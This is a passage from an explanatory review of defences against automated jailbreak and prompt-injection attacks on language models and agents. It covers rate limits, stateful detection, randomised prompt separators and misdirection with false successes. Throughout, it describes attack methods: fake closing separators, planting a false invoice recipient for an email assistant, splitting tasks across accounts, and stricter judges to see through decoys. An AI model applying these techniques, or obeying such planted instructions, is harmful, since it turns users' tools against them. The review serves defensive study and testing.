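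Zhang and colleagues did run a smaller adaptive test, with 36 variations designed to defeat particular parts of AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and 2 of those still worked with AgentSentry in place. The other defences did much worse against a search, but the tests aren't equivalent. With only 19 working attacks, the data are consistent with a true miss rate from about 1% to 33%.

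In a separate test, the team spread attacks over longer tasks, for instance by hiding instructions in the agent's memory or dividing them among several sources. AgentSentry missed 11 of 96 attacks and wrongly intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless tasks. It did worse as the gap between the planted text and the harmful action grew.

The two variations that survived the adaptive test presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact and contained no hidden command. For example, if the user asks the email assistant to send the invoices to the accountant, an attacker could plant his own address as the accountant's. The assistant would then follow the user's instruction and send the invoices to the attacker. AgentSentry looks for words that give the agent orders and cannot check whether an address is correct.

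## Query limits, cross-request detection and randomised prompts

Even without a better filter, a company can make the attacker's search slower or harder to steer by limiting attempts, looking for signs of a search across many requests, or changing the prompt around the attacker's text for each request. Most tests of these defences used image classifiers or chat models, and few involved agents with tools.

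### Rationing attempts

The formula for repeated attempts also shows how many an attacker needs. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of working, the overall chance of success reaches 50% when

*N* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).

An attacker who succeeds on 4.5% of attempts needs 16 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success, and one who succeeds on 0.1% needs 693. The table converts these numbers into accounts for the chat attacker and messages for the email attacker, assuming that employees' assistants read half of the messages he sends.

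| Chance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Accounts, at 5 attempts each | Accounts, at 50 attempts each | Emails, if assistants read half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 16 | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| 0.9% | 77 | 16 | 2 | 154 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 139 | 14 | 1,386 |

A rate limit without a ban only delays the attacker. At five attempts a day, 693 attempts would take one account 139 days.

Companies can't set a general limit this low, because ordinary users send too many requests. Successful PAIR attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries, which an office worker might send in a morning. Even a tighter limit might not be enough. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, allowed PAIR only twelve queries for each of 50 dangerous biology questions. The share that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly still rose from 15% to 63%, and GPT-5's rose from 1% to 13%.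 The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers may have been guesses.

A company could instead count only the prompts that its filter flags. But if the filter flags 1% of harmless requests, banning accounts at the first flag would lock out 63% of honest users within 100 requests. Waiting until the fifth flag would reduce that to about 0.3%, but it would give an attacker about five attempts per account.

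How much a ban helps therefore depends on how hard or expensive it is to open a new account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, assume that each account requires something like a fee, a valid phone number or a credit card. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, argue that attackers can create fake accounts for almost nothing. Identity checks would help, since 139 verified identities are much harder to get than 139 email addresses, but they do less against attackers who use stolen keys, because those keys are already tied to their owners' identities.

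### Why planted text escapes these limits

An account limit applies to whoever sends requests to the assistant, which in an indirect injection is the employee. If the email attacker sends one message to each of 693 employees, and each employee's assistant reads it, the attacker gets 693 attempts while each account shows one ordinary request. A single public web page could reach as many agents without the attacker sending any messages.

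These attempts may be far from independent. If every assistant runs the same model and receives the same text, an injection that fails on the first may fail on nearly all of them. Varying the wording would help the attacker, as would differences between the employees' tasks.

The company can limit mail from unknown senders, but the attacker can use more addresses. Limits are more effective if he tests his messages on the vendor's service, where the tests go through his own account and count towards its limits. If he uses an open model on his own computer, the vendor sees none of these tests.

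### Looking for a search across requests

Stateful detection, which compares each request with earlier ones, began with image classifiers. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker without the model's weights has to find the alteration by trial and error, usually by sending thousands of similar images.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that stores a numerical summary of every image an account has recently sent. For each new image, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service can ban the account. The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

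Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, as long as the attacker could keep opening accounts. One averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections per success, and the other 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, close to the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images. The team then disguised the second attack's queries by rotating, brightening or otherwise changing the images. When these disguised attacks succeeded, they still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

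*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this detector as vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Its own system keeps one record for all accounts and rejects any image too similar to an earlier one. In the original tests, no attack succeeded. The record resets once a day, but the developers estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years to succeed if the attacker waited for each reset.

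Feng and colleagues beat Blacklight and three other detectors by learning from which images they rejected. The attack program first sends test images to find out how different two images must be for the detector to accept both. It then runs an ordinary attack with the images spaced just far enough apart, and replaces any that the detector rejects. The best versions raised success rates from near zero to almost 100% on several datasets. The team also changed the detectors to try to resist the new attack, but the attack's success rate stayed high.

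*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds a check on how the classifier's results change over a sequence of queries. This pattern may be harder for an attacker to hide than the similarity between images, because the attacker's search depends on those results.

### From images to prompts

Attack prompts can be harder to match to one another than altered images. GPTFuzz reuses long templates, which a similarity check might catch. PAIR varies the story and argument, so two attempts at the same goal may share few words.

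Brown and colleagues' detector looks for suspicious users instead of similar prompts. They designed it to catch attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions in a chat. A version of Llama Guard scores each prompt, and the system keeps the 30 most suspicious from the user's history of up to 400 prompts. A second model reads those 30 and decides whether to block the user.

The results are given as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard in both roles, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

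A simpler version that kept only the most recent prompts failed when attackers sent enough harmless prompts to push the suspicious ones out of the record. Keeping the most suspicious prompts instead made this harder, but harmless filler still raised the false-alarm rate significantly. The system also has to link all the prompts to one user, so attackers can evade it by using multiple accounts, just as they can evade a ban. PAIR may be easier to catch than the split-up questions, because the trained Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.89 on individual jailbreak prompts.

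*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that doesn't need accounts because it learns from every refusal. A small model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the chat model. If the chat model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to produce prompts that make refusals more likely in similar cases. It also limits repeated updates in the same direction, since a search sends many variations on one idea.

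Against the attack program AutoDAN, Llama Guard's measure of harmful output was 0.67 with no defence, 0.40 with a fixed rewriter and 0.23 with one that kept learning, which suggests that learning during the attack helps. However, the system recognises refusals using a list of 208 phrases, so if the chat model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the rewriter may be trained on that mistake. The system also retrains on earlier harmless examples, which should limit the damage.

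Developers have had to connect separate requests in real investigations. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 threat report on fraudsters who used language models at each stage of applying for jobs, and argue that the provider needed to examine many users' requests together to find such a scheme. This kind of investigation works better against a long-running fraud than against an automated search, which may find a working prompt within a few dozen queries.

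To detect the email attacker, a vendor that handles mail for many companies could check incoming messages for the same hidden instruction in different mailboxes. This might catch recurring templates like those Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, but an attacker could have a model reword every message to evade it.

### Changing the prompt between attempts

Developers often place separators (markers) around untrusted text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the separators can add a fake closing one, so that the rest of the text appears to come from the developer. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, try to prevent this with Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). For every request, PPA picks a random pair of separators from a list, puts the user's input between them, and names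 the pair in the system prompt. These steps take about 0.06 milliseconds.

The team started with 100 separators and tested them against variations of the 20 strongest attacks in its collection. It kept the 20 separators that failed less than 20% of the time, then had a language model create and refine new versions over several rounds. The final list had 84 separators, which each failed at most 10% of the time and had an average failure rate of no more than 5%. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji separators always failed at least 10% of the time.

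If the attacker knows the whole list and guesses one separator, the chance that an attempt works is

*P* = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *P̄*,

where *n* is the number of separators and *P̄* is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. The formula assumes that a correct guess always works. With 84 separators and a *P̄* of 5%, *P* is about 6.1%, so an attacker would pass even odds at the 11th independent attempt. A longer list would make guessing harder but couldn't bring *P* below 5%.

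Wang and colleagues tested PPA with 1,200 fixed prompts from 12 families of attack and sent each prompt five times to each of four models. The models had no tools and only had to summarise user-supplied text. Another language model judged whether each attack worked.

| Model | Attacks blocked | Attempts for even odds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.17% | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 98.08% | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.73% | 16 |
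| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.83% | 9 |

The paper claims a block rate above 98% across models, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached it. The averages also hide weak spots, such as role-playing attacks, which succeeded 33.4% of the time on Llama. The main results don't include the same attacks without PPA, so it is unclear how much of the blocking was due to PPA rather than the models themselves.

The wording of the instruction that accompanies the separators also matters. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95% across five wordings. Even the best wording did much worse than the defence did in the main test, which may have used easier attacks or better separators.

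### Retests and adaptive attackers

None of these tests used an automated attacker that could revise its prompts, and Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks for future work. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) retested PPA with 16 fixed prompts, again without an adaptive attacker. Liu also co-wrote the original PPA paper.

One newer prompt, which used disguised spelling and an urgent tone, beat the original PPA in 88 of 100 attempts on Llama 3.3 70B. An older prompt that split its instruction into parts succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, although attacks of that type had succeeded 1.6% of the time on the same model in the original study. A low average success rate across many fixed prompts can therefore hide a single prompt that usually works, and automated searches try to find such prompts.

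Dorzhiev and Liu also tested a version that uses the time, a session number and a random value to create new separators for every request. The newer prompt's success rate fell from 88% to 38% on Llama. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell only from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked to repeat its separators, the model did so every time with both versions, but separators leaked from the new version were useless for later requests.

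Unpredictability may not explain the improvement on Llama. The newer prompt was fixed and did not use leaked separators, so it could not have benefited from PPA reusing them. The new separators are also all long, with clear labels, a format the original study had already found to work well.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. It studies planted text that imitates the punctuation of structured data, so that a model mistakes the text for part of the data's structure. Adding random strings to the names of data fields cut the attack's success rate from 31–43% to at most 3%. The rate stayed that low even when the attacker guessed the random string correctly, so the protection did not depend on keeping the string secret.

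Tests of other defences suggest that PPA would do worse against an adaptive search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for agents. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to revise attacks over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked replies before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

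PPA also relies on the model respecting the separators. Random separators make any one attempt less informative, because a prompt may work with one pair and fail with the next. An attacker can compensate by trying each prompt several times and keeping those that work most often. This takes more queries, so PPA would be more useful alongside a limit on attempts than on its own.

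## Replacing refusals with false successes

When a filter refuses an attack prompt, the attacker's program records a failure and tries again. If the program instead gets a harmless reply that looks like the answer the attacker wanted, it may record a success and stop. Answering detected attacks with such replies is called detect-and-misdirect. It relies on the same filters as detect-and-block but also exploits the mistakes of the attacker's judge. All the tests below used chat models without tools.

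### ProAct: ending the search early

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProAct, which replaces refusals with false successes. One model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the user's intent is malicious. Another checks whether the protected model has refused a harmful request. Once an attack is detected, a third model, the defender, receives a short description of the topic and writes a harmless reply meant to look harmful. A stand-in for the attacker's judge then rates the reply as safe or unsafe and gives its reasons. If the rating is safe, the defender uses those reasons to write a more convincing version.

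If the chat attacker asks for a scam letter, ProAct might agree to help and print a long string of symbols that it falsely claims is the encoded letter. Many of ProAct's replies used fake encodings like this. When the defender could choose its own approach, 91% of its replies fooled the stand-in judge, after about two tries on average. When it had to use one particular encoding, between 73% and 84% did.

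Zhao and colleagues also had a separate judge score 100 of these replies from 1 to 5 for compliance with the harmful request. The average was 4.80 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 4.52 with GPT-5. A person would probably be harder to fool because they could try to decode the string. An attack program could also try this, or it could reject every encoded reply.

The main tests covered six models, including Vicuna, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4.1-mini, and four attacks, including PAIR, TAP and X-Teaming. The requests came from four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. ProAct brought the attack success rate below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations of model, attack and collection. In the best cases, the rate fell from 94% to 2% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 82% to 2% on Llama 3 8B. On AIR-Bench, a larger collection of harmful requests, it fell by an average of 42 percentage points.

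ProAct's filter would have stopped some of these attacks even with honest refusals. A test on GPT-OSS with 3,817 AIR-Bench requests separates the filter's effect from that of the false successes.

| Defence | PAIR's ASR | X-Teaming's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 88.7% |
| Intent check with refusals | 0.9% | 86.6% |
| Intent check with false successes | 0.6% | 29.7% |

PAIR rarely worked on this model anyway. Against X-Teaming, the intent check did almost nothing until ProAct replaced its refusals with false successes.

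A weak filter can be useful here because it may need to catch the attack only once. A filter that detects 20% of an attacker's prompts will detect at least one of ten independent prompts 89% of the time. If the defence responds to that prompt with a convincing false success, the attacker stops, perhaps before finding a prompt that works, whereas a blocked attacker would keep trying. In the AIR-Bench tests, roughly 70% of successful defences came from the attacker's judge accepting a false success, though the share ranged from 29% to 95% across attacks and models.

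Zhao and colleagues argue that refusals also help attackers improve. Of the PAIR attacks that eventually beat an input filter, 12% had done so by the first step, 36% by the third and all by the fifth. This is weak evidence, because the figures include only successful attacks and so had to reach 100%. An attacker who learned nothing from refusals would also accumulate successes by trying again.

ProAct worked better with a stronger defender model. Replacing GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5 as the defender lowered the attack success rate from 35% to 19%, while the same change to the stand-in judge lowered it only from 20% to 17%. Attackers who keep searching after a claimed success are a bigger concern, because most of ProAct's benefit comes from stopping the search.

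### A limit that more attempts can't raise

Soosahabi and Namsani calculated how much misdirection helps when the attacker can check some of his claimed successes. As in their analysis of blocking, they assumed the worst case, in which the undefended model would give a harmful reply to every prompt.

If the filter misses a harmful reply, the attacker receives it and his judge accepts it with probability 1 − β_A. If the filter catches it, the attacker receives a false success and his judge accepts that with probability γ. A false success that the judge accepts is a misdirection-induced false positive. On each attempt,

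P(accepts a real success) = β_D(1 − β_A)

P(accepts a false success) = γ(1 − β_D).

The judge's positive predictive value is the real share of everything it accepts:

PPV = β_D(1 − β_A) / [β_D(1 − β_A) + γ(1 − β_D)].

As before, an attacker who checks *K* accepted replies at random has a success rate of at most 1 − (1 − PPV)ᴷ in one cycle. With this PPV, the limit becomes

ASR ≤ 1 − (1 + β_D(1 − β_A) / (γ(1 − β_D)))⁻ᴷ.

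The number of attempts, *N*, does not appear in this formula. More attempts increase real and false successes in the same proportion, so a randomly chosen reply is no more likely to be a real success.

Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful replies, the judge misses 10% of real successes, and it accepts 70% of false ones. On average, 100 attempts would produce these results:

| What the attacker receives | Replies | Accepted by his judge |
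|---|---|---|
| A harmful reply that the filter missed | 5 | 4.5 |
| A false success | 95 | 66.5 |
| Total | 100 | 71 |

Only about 6% of the replies the judge accepts are real successes, so an attacker who checks one has at most a 6% chance of success. Checking five raises the limit to 28%. If the defender blocked attacks instead, with the same filter and judge, the attacker would have a 99% chance of success after 100 attempts and would need to check only one accepted reply, because every accepted reply would be real.

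In this example, misdirection has hidden the real successes among false ones but has not prevented any of them. An attacker who checked all 71 accepted replies would again have a 99% chance of finding at least one real success. At ten minutes per check, this would take about 12 hours, which is a serious burden for someone who wants hundreds of harmful answers, but perhaps not for someone who wants only one.

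The limit also applies only to a single cycle. An attacker who made one check in each of 11 independent cycles would have about even odds of success, the same as with 11 checks in one cycle. He could do better if his judge gave real successes higher scores than false ones, because he could check the highest-scoring results first.

A good filter still matters, since lowering its miss rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the limit to about 1% for one check and 6% for five. But if the attacker found a judge that accepted only 10% of false successes, the limits with the original filter would rise to 32% and 86%. The defence therefore depends heavily on γ, which the defender can influence but not control.

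### CMPE: writing a convincing false success

Soosahabi and Namsani developed Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE) to test the idea. When the filter detects an attack, a small language model builds a reply in three parts.

- It writes one or two friendly sentences that seem to accept the request.
- CMPE removes the punctuation from the request, inserts some connecting words and shuffles the result. The model expands this jumble into about 200 words of readable text.
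- It ends with a detailed follow-up question about the request.

For the scam letter, the reply might begin by praising the goal of writing persuasively, continue with a vague passage about banks, customers and trust, and then ask who the readers are. The passage seems relevant because it uses words from the request, but shuffling them has removed the relationships that made them a request for a scam.

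Models with normal safety training often refuse to process harmful requests even for this purpose, so Soosahabi and Namsani used the same altered Llama 3 as in their other tests. They also tried simply telling this model to write a safe but misleading answer. Some of the high-scoring replies were harmful, and many of the safe ones scored low because the judge rated them irrelevant. CMPE's shuffling therefore makes the replies safer as well as more convincing. Judge scores were also noticeably lower without the follow-up question.

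The researchers wrote CMPE replies to 500 AdvBench requests and had six judges score each reply ten times. They compared these scores with the same judges' scores for openly harmful answers.

| Judge | False successes accepted (γ) | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 43% | 5% |
| StrongREJECT's rubric on GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 1% |
| GPTFuzz's classifier | 72% | 21% |
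| StrongREJECT's rubric on Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 9% |
| PAIR's rubric on GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 7% |

StrongREJECT's results are striking because it is meant to catch empty jailbreaks like these. Llama Guard may have done worst because its input includes the request as well as the reply, and all the requests here were harmful.

With these error rates, 100 attempts and one check, the calculated limit on the attacker's success was at most 16.5% for all 30 pairings of filter and judge, and below 10% for 27 of them. With blocking, more than half of the limits were above 90%. These limits were calculated from judge scores under the formula's assumptions, so they needed testing in complete attacks.

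### Complete attacks on two chat models

The complete attacks used the same 50 goals, attack programs and targets as the earlier blocking tests. Llama Guard was again the filter, but CMPE replaced the harmful replies that Llama Guard caught. Soosahabi and Namsani checked that the CMPE replies contained nothing harmful, and verified the other claimed successes as before. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for blocking and the second is for misdirection.

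| Attack | Target | Claimed successes | Verified successes | Average length of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 23 → 48 | 10 → 0 | 37.5 → 6.8 iterations |
| GPTFuzz | Altered Llama 3 | 22 → 48 | 10 → 1 | 34.0 → 6.4 iterations |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 → 43 | 5 → 0 | 45.4 → 20.4 iterations |
| PAIR | Altered Llama 3 | 12 → 47 | 5 → 0 | 41.4 → 15.8 iterations |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6 → 5 | 3 → 0 | 18.8 → 19.2 epochs |
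| AutoDAN-Turbo | Altered Llama 3 | 13 → 26 | 8 → 0 | 16.3 → 13.0 epochs |

The verified success rate fell from 20% to between 0% and 2% for GPTFuzz, from 10% to 0% for PAIR, and from between 6% and 16% to 0% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Across all runs, the attackers claimed 217 successes against misdirection, and only one was real. The individual rates are less certain than the overall result because, with 50 goals, a result of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. This is also roughly the limit the researchers had calculated for PAIR's judge against Llama Guard.

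Most of the PAIR and GPTFuzz searches ended because the judge accepted a false success. In AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks on Vicuna, however, 45 of the 50 runs used their whole budget without reporting a success. Soosahabi and Namsani think that CMPE had corrupted the scores AutoDAN-Turbo uses to choose strategies. That is possible, but there had been only three successes against the same target with blocking, and the drop to zero with CMPE could be due to chance.

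Each run ended at the first claimed success, so the attackers could not discard a false one and continue. GPTFuzz stopped after about seven of its 50 permitted attempts. At that pace, an attacker willing to check about seven replies per goal could use the whole budget and might recover much of the original 20% success rate. The results are therefore good evidence that CMPE fools unmodified attack programs, but they show little about how well it works against a person who runs one of those programs, checks each claimed success, and continues after a false one.

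Other defenders use misleading replies to prolong an attack instead of ending it. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chat models in which one component delays the attacker with ambiguous answers and another offers advice that sounds useful but isn't. A third analyses the attacker's behaviour, and a fourth coordinates the response. In tests on models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, HoneyTrap lowered attack success rates by an average of 69% compared with other defences and more than doubled a measure of the resources attackers used. The team designed this measure and assembled the test conversations itself.

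### Attackers who expect false successes

An attacker who knows about misdirection can use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani tested this by requiring several of their six judges to agree. The table shows the calculated limits when the filter misses 5% of harmful replies.

| Judges that must agree | Minimum score | False successes accepted (γ) | Real successes missed | Limit with one check | Limit with five checks |
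|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 of 6 | 0.9 | 31% | 8% | 14% | 52% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 23% | 72% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

Soosahabi and Namsani describe this as a trade-off, because the strictest rule also misses more real successes. But on these figures, the strictest rule helps the attacker far more than it hurts him. Under the loosest rule, 100 attempts would produce about five real successes and 67 false ones. Under the strictest, they would produce about four real successes and eight false ones, few enough for him to check them all.

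The strict judge might do worse in practice because it was tested on direct, openly harmful answers. Real attacks often get answers that are written as stories or otherwise disguised, which judges are more likely to miss. The attacker also has to run six judges on every reply. A better filter would help the defender, since a 1% miss rate would lower the limits for the strictest rule to 9% for one check and 39% for five.

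Soosahabi and Namsani also adapted PAIR and ran it against Vicuna. They told its judge that the target might return replies that seemed cooperative but contained nothing usable, and instructed it to score these low. When the judge accepted a reply, the program sent the same prompt three more times and recorded a success only if at least two of the new replies also passed.

Against misdirection, the adapted PAIR achieved 2 of its 50 goals (4%), while the standard version achieved none. Against blocking, the adapted version achieved 5 (10%). Misdirection was still the better defense, but the difference between two and five successes could easily be due to chance. Of the 37 successes the judge accepted under misdirection, 35 were still false.

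Repeating the prompt probably helped little because the filter can catch it each time and CMPE can generate another convincing reply. An attacker might learn more by comparing the replies. Real instructions should agree on the main steps, but CMPE's replies may not, because it reshuffles the request each time. The attacker could also generate thousands of CMPE replies and train a classifier to recognise them. Soosahabi and Namsani tested neither method.

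Attackers have developed similar checks for honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up to attract and study them. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, notes that scripts already exist to identify common honeypots, so even automated attacks may avoid poorly disguised decoys. A fixed pattern of a friendly opening, a vague story and a question could become just as recognisable. The review also notes that attackers who fear a decoy may try known, low-effort methods before risking a valuable new one, which could benefit defenders.

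Misdirection offers much less protection against a prompt the attacker has already found on another model. It does nothing when the filter misses the reply, so a single replay still has the 4.5% chance of success calculated earlier. It can still make the result harder to recognise and mislead any new search that starts from the replayed prompt.

### Why the results may not carry over to agents

Soosahabi and Namsani present misdirection as a defence for agents, but they leave testing it on a complete agent with tools to future work. They also mention a later study that used deception against a different kind of attack, in which outsiders copy the software around an agent.

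The email attacker can confirm a success by looking in his inbox, so γ makes no difference to him. He also never sees the assistant's reply. If the assistant detected his hidden instruction and falsely reported that it had forwarded the invoices, the report would alarm the employee without deceiving the attacker. To mislead him, the company would have to fake something he can observe, such as a visit to a link he controls.

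Misdirection is more suitable when an attacker talks to the agent directly, but the software around the agent still has to block the email or payment.

### Users flagged by mistake

With the same filter, blocking and misdirection affect the same number of innocent users, but misdirection may leave them worse off. Suppose an employee who wants to warn her colleagues asks an assistant how a suspicious email works, and the filter misclassifies this as a request to write one. After a refusal, she would know to rephrase the question or ask someone else. CMPE would instead give her a friendly answer built from her own scrambled words, with a follow-up question that encourages her to continue. She might waste time on the answer or, worse, believe it.

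Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct does not reduce a model's usefulness. They base this on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about matters such as length and format. GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model got exactly the same scores with and without ProAct. In a separate test on 100 IFEval tasks, ProAct added only about three tokens of output per request, so it probably wrote few or no false replies. These results show that ProAct usually leaves ordinary requests alone. But IFEval requests rarely resemble attacks, so the tests don't show what happens to people whose harmless requests look suspicious.

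Requests of that kind can closely resemble attacks. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an attacker works up to asking for an article that asserts a president is an addict. Elsewhere, they list a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as a harmless query. They claim that HoneyTrap leaves harmless users unaffected, and they tested it on 100 harmless conversations and 100 attacks.

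A milder form of misdirection might do less damage. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a filter that removes concrete steps and settings from a dangerous answer but keeps general information on the topic. The attacker may think he is making progress, and a wrongly flagged user still learns something. The employee might get an accurate explanation of why scam emails work, without a template for writing one. This is safer for her than an invented story, though it is hard to decide which details to remove.

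Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effects on ordinary users. They accept that a clear refusal is sometimes needed as a warning or to explain policy. They suggest that a separate component could choose between refusal and misdirection based on the severity of the threat and the filter's confidence. They also warn that training a general-purpose model to mislead could make it more likely to invent or confuse things elsewhere.

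A company could also refuse honestly at first and use misdirection only after an account triggers several alarms. As with bans, waiting until the fifth alarm would spare nearly all honest users, but the attacker would get four honest refusals per account and could open new accounts to get more. The delay would also weaken ProAct's main advantage, that one early detection can end the search.

False successes can also mislead safety testers, because many of them use the same judges as attackers. A tester who ran GPTFuzz against Vicuna with CMPE and trusted its judge would report that 48 of 50 jailbreaks succeeded, when none did. The developer could avoid this by giving trusted testers a record of which replies were deliberate false successes, but outside researchers without that record would have to check the claimed successes themselves.

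## Distorting the attacker's feedback over a conversation

A false success can end a search early, but the defence has to recognise the attack first. D-Judge, which Gong and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, avoids this requirement by rewriting every reply from a chat model. The rewriting is meant to change the score from the attacker's judge without changing the reply's meaning. HoneyTrap depends on detection, but it tries to keep a suspected attacker busy instead of ending the attack. All tests of both systems used chat models without tools.

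### How rewording misleads a search

In multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo and X-Teaming, the judge's score for each reply determines whether the attack moves on or tries again. The judge has access only to the reply the defended system returns, so D-Judge can change the score by rewording that reply.

Suppose the chat attacker is working towards a scam letter, and an accurate judge would score three successive replies 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. After rewording, they score 4, 4 and 5. The second reply was progress, but it scores no higher than the first, so the program rewrites a prompt that was working. If it reaches the third reply, it stops and reports success without a complete letter.

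Gong and colleagues found that rewording only the first reply made X-Teaming succeed less often against GPT-4o. This is useful evidence because Soosahabi and Namsani analyse one cycle at a time and leave open how a false score in one cycle affects the next.

One published example is a reply to a question about illegal downloads. The original explains that some people use file-sharing sites and may face fines or jail. The reworded version tells the reader to use such sites and accept the penalties. This rewording raised Llama Guard's estimated probability that the reply was unsafe from 47% to almost 100%, and raised a judge's score from 3 to 4 out of 5. A more cautious version of the same reply lowered the probability to 20% and the score to 2.

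The three versions contain much the same information, but telling someone to break the law is different from reporting that others do. D-Judge instructs the rewriter to remove warnings and support the user's goal without adding any facts, so it preserves a reply's usable content better than the reply's attitude.

### Paired data and the equivalence check

A defender doesn't know which judge an attacker will use, and judges score on different scales. Gong and colleagues therefore trained D-Judge on comparisons between replies instead of on any one judge's scores.

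They started with 17,988 replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of model replies labelled for safety. They chose moderately harmful ones, since a small change in wording is more likely to shift their scores. A language model wrote five versions of each reply to sound more harmful and five to sound less harmful. For an original reply *r* and a new version *r*′, the change is

Δ*p* = *p*(*r*′) − *p*(*r*),

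where *p* is Llama Guard's estimated probability that a reply is unsafe. The team looked for versions that moved *p* in the intended direction and passed an equivalence check.

The check uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The new version must follow from the original, which should prevent added claims, and the original must follow from the new version, which should prevent lost ones. For example, if the original is "the letter mentions a bank and a deadline", the rewrite "the letter mentions a bank" would fail because the deadline doesn't follow from it.

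People compared the original and reworded versions of 100 replies and judged whether each pair offered the same amount of actionable information. The published error rates imply that they judged 75 pairs to be equal. The automatic check accepted 60 pairs, including 54 of those 75. So about one in ten accepted rewrites had changed the amount of actionable information, and the check rejected 21 rewrites that people had judged equal.

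### Two stages of training

The rewriter is a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learned from 64,902 pairs. Each pair had a less harmful-sounding version of a reply as the input, *A*, and a more harmful-sounding version as the target, *A*′. Training minimised

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*a*′ₜ | *A*, *a*′₁, …, *a*′ₜ₋₁),

so the rewriter became more likely to produce each token of the target, given the input and the tokens before it.

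Copying examples doesn't directly teach the rewriter which of two acceptable versions will score higher. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, used 44,635 pairs of versions of the same reply, with the one Llama Guard rated more likely to be unsafe marked as preferred. If *y*⁺ is the preferred version, *y*⁻ the other and *x* the original reply with its instructions, the loss is

*L* = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]).

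Here π is the probability the rewriter gives to a version, and π₀ is the probability given by a fixed copy of the rewriter saved after the first stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the rewriter favours *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ more strongly than the fixed copy does. This comparison also discourages the rewriter from drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage.

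After the first stage, 58.7% of rewrites passed the equivalence check and raised the score GPT-4o gave on a scale from 1 to 10. After the second stage, 70.2% did. On a four-point scale, the share rose from 41.8% to 54.1%. Rewrites succeeded least often on the four-point scale, perhaps because it has a separate level for replies that sound harmful but are too vague to use.

While running, D-Judge applies the same equivalence check to each new rewrite and, if the first fails, tries up to five more times.

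### Five attacks on GPT-4o

Gong and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, using 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. GPT-4o was also the attacker's judge. The table compares D-Judge with ProAct, which sends the attacker false successes, and with Qwen3Guard, the most effective of the three guard models tested.

| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | ProAct | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
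| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 72.9% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 43.4% | 6.3% |
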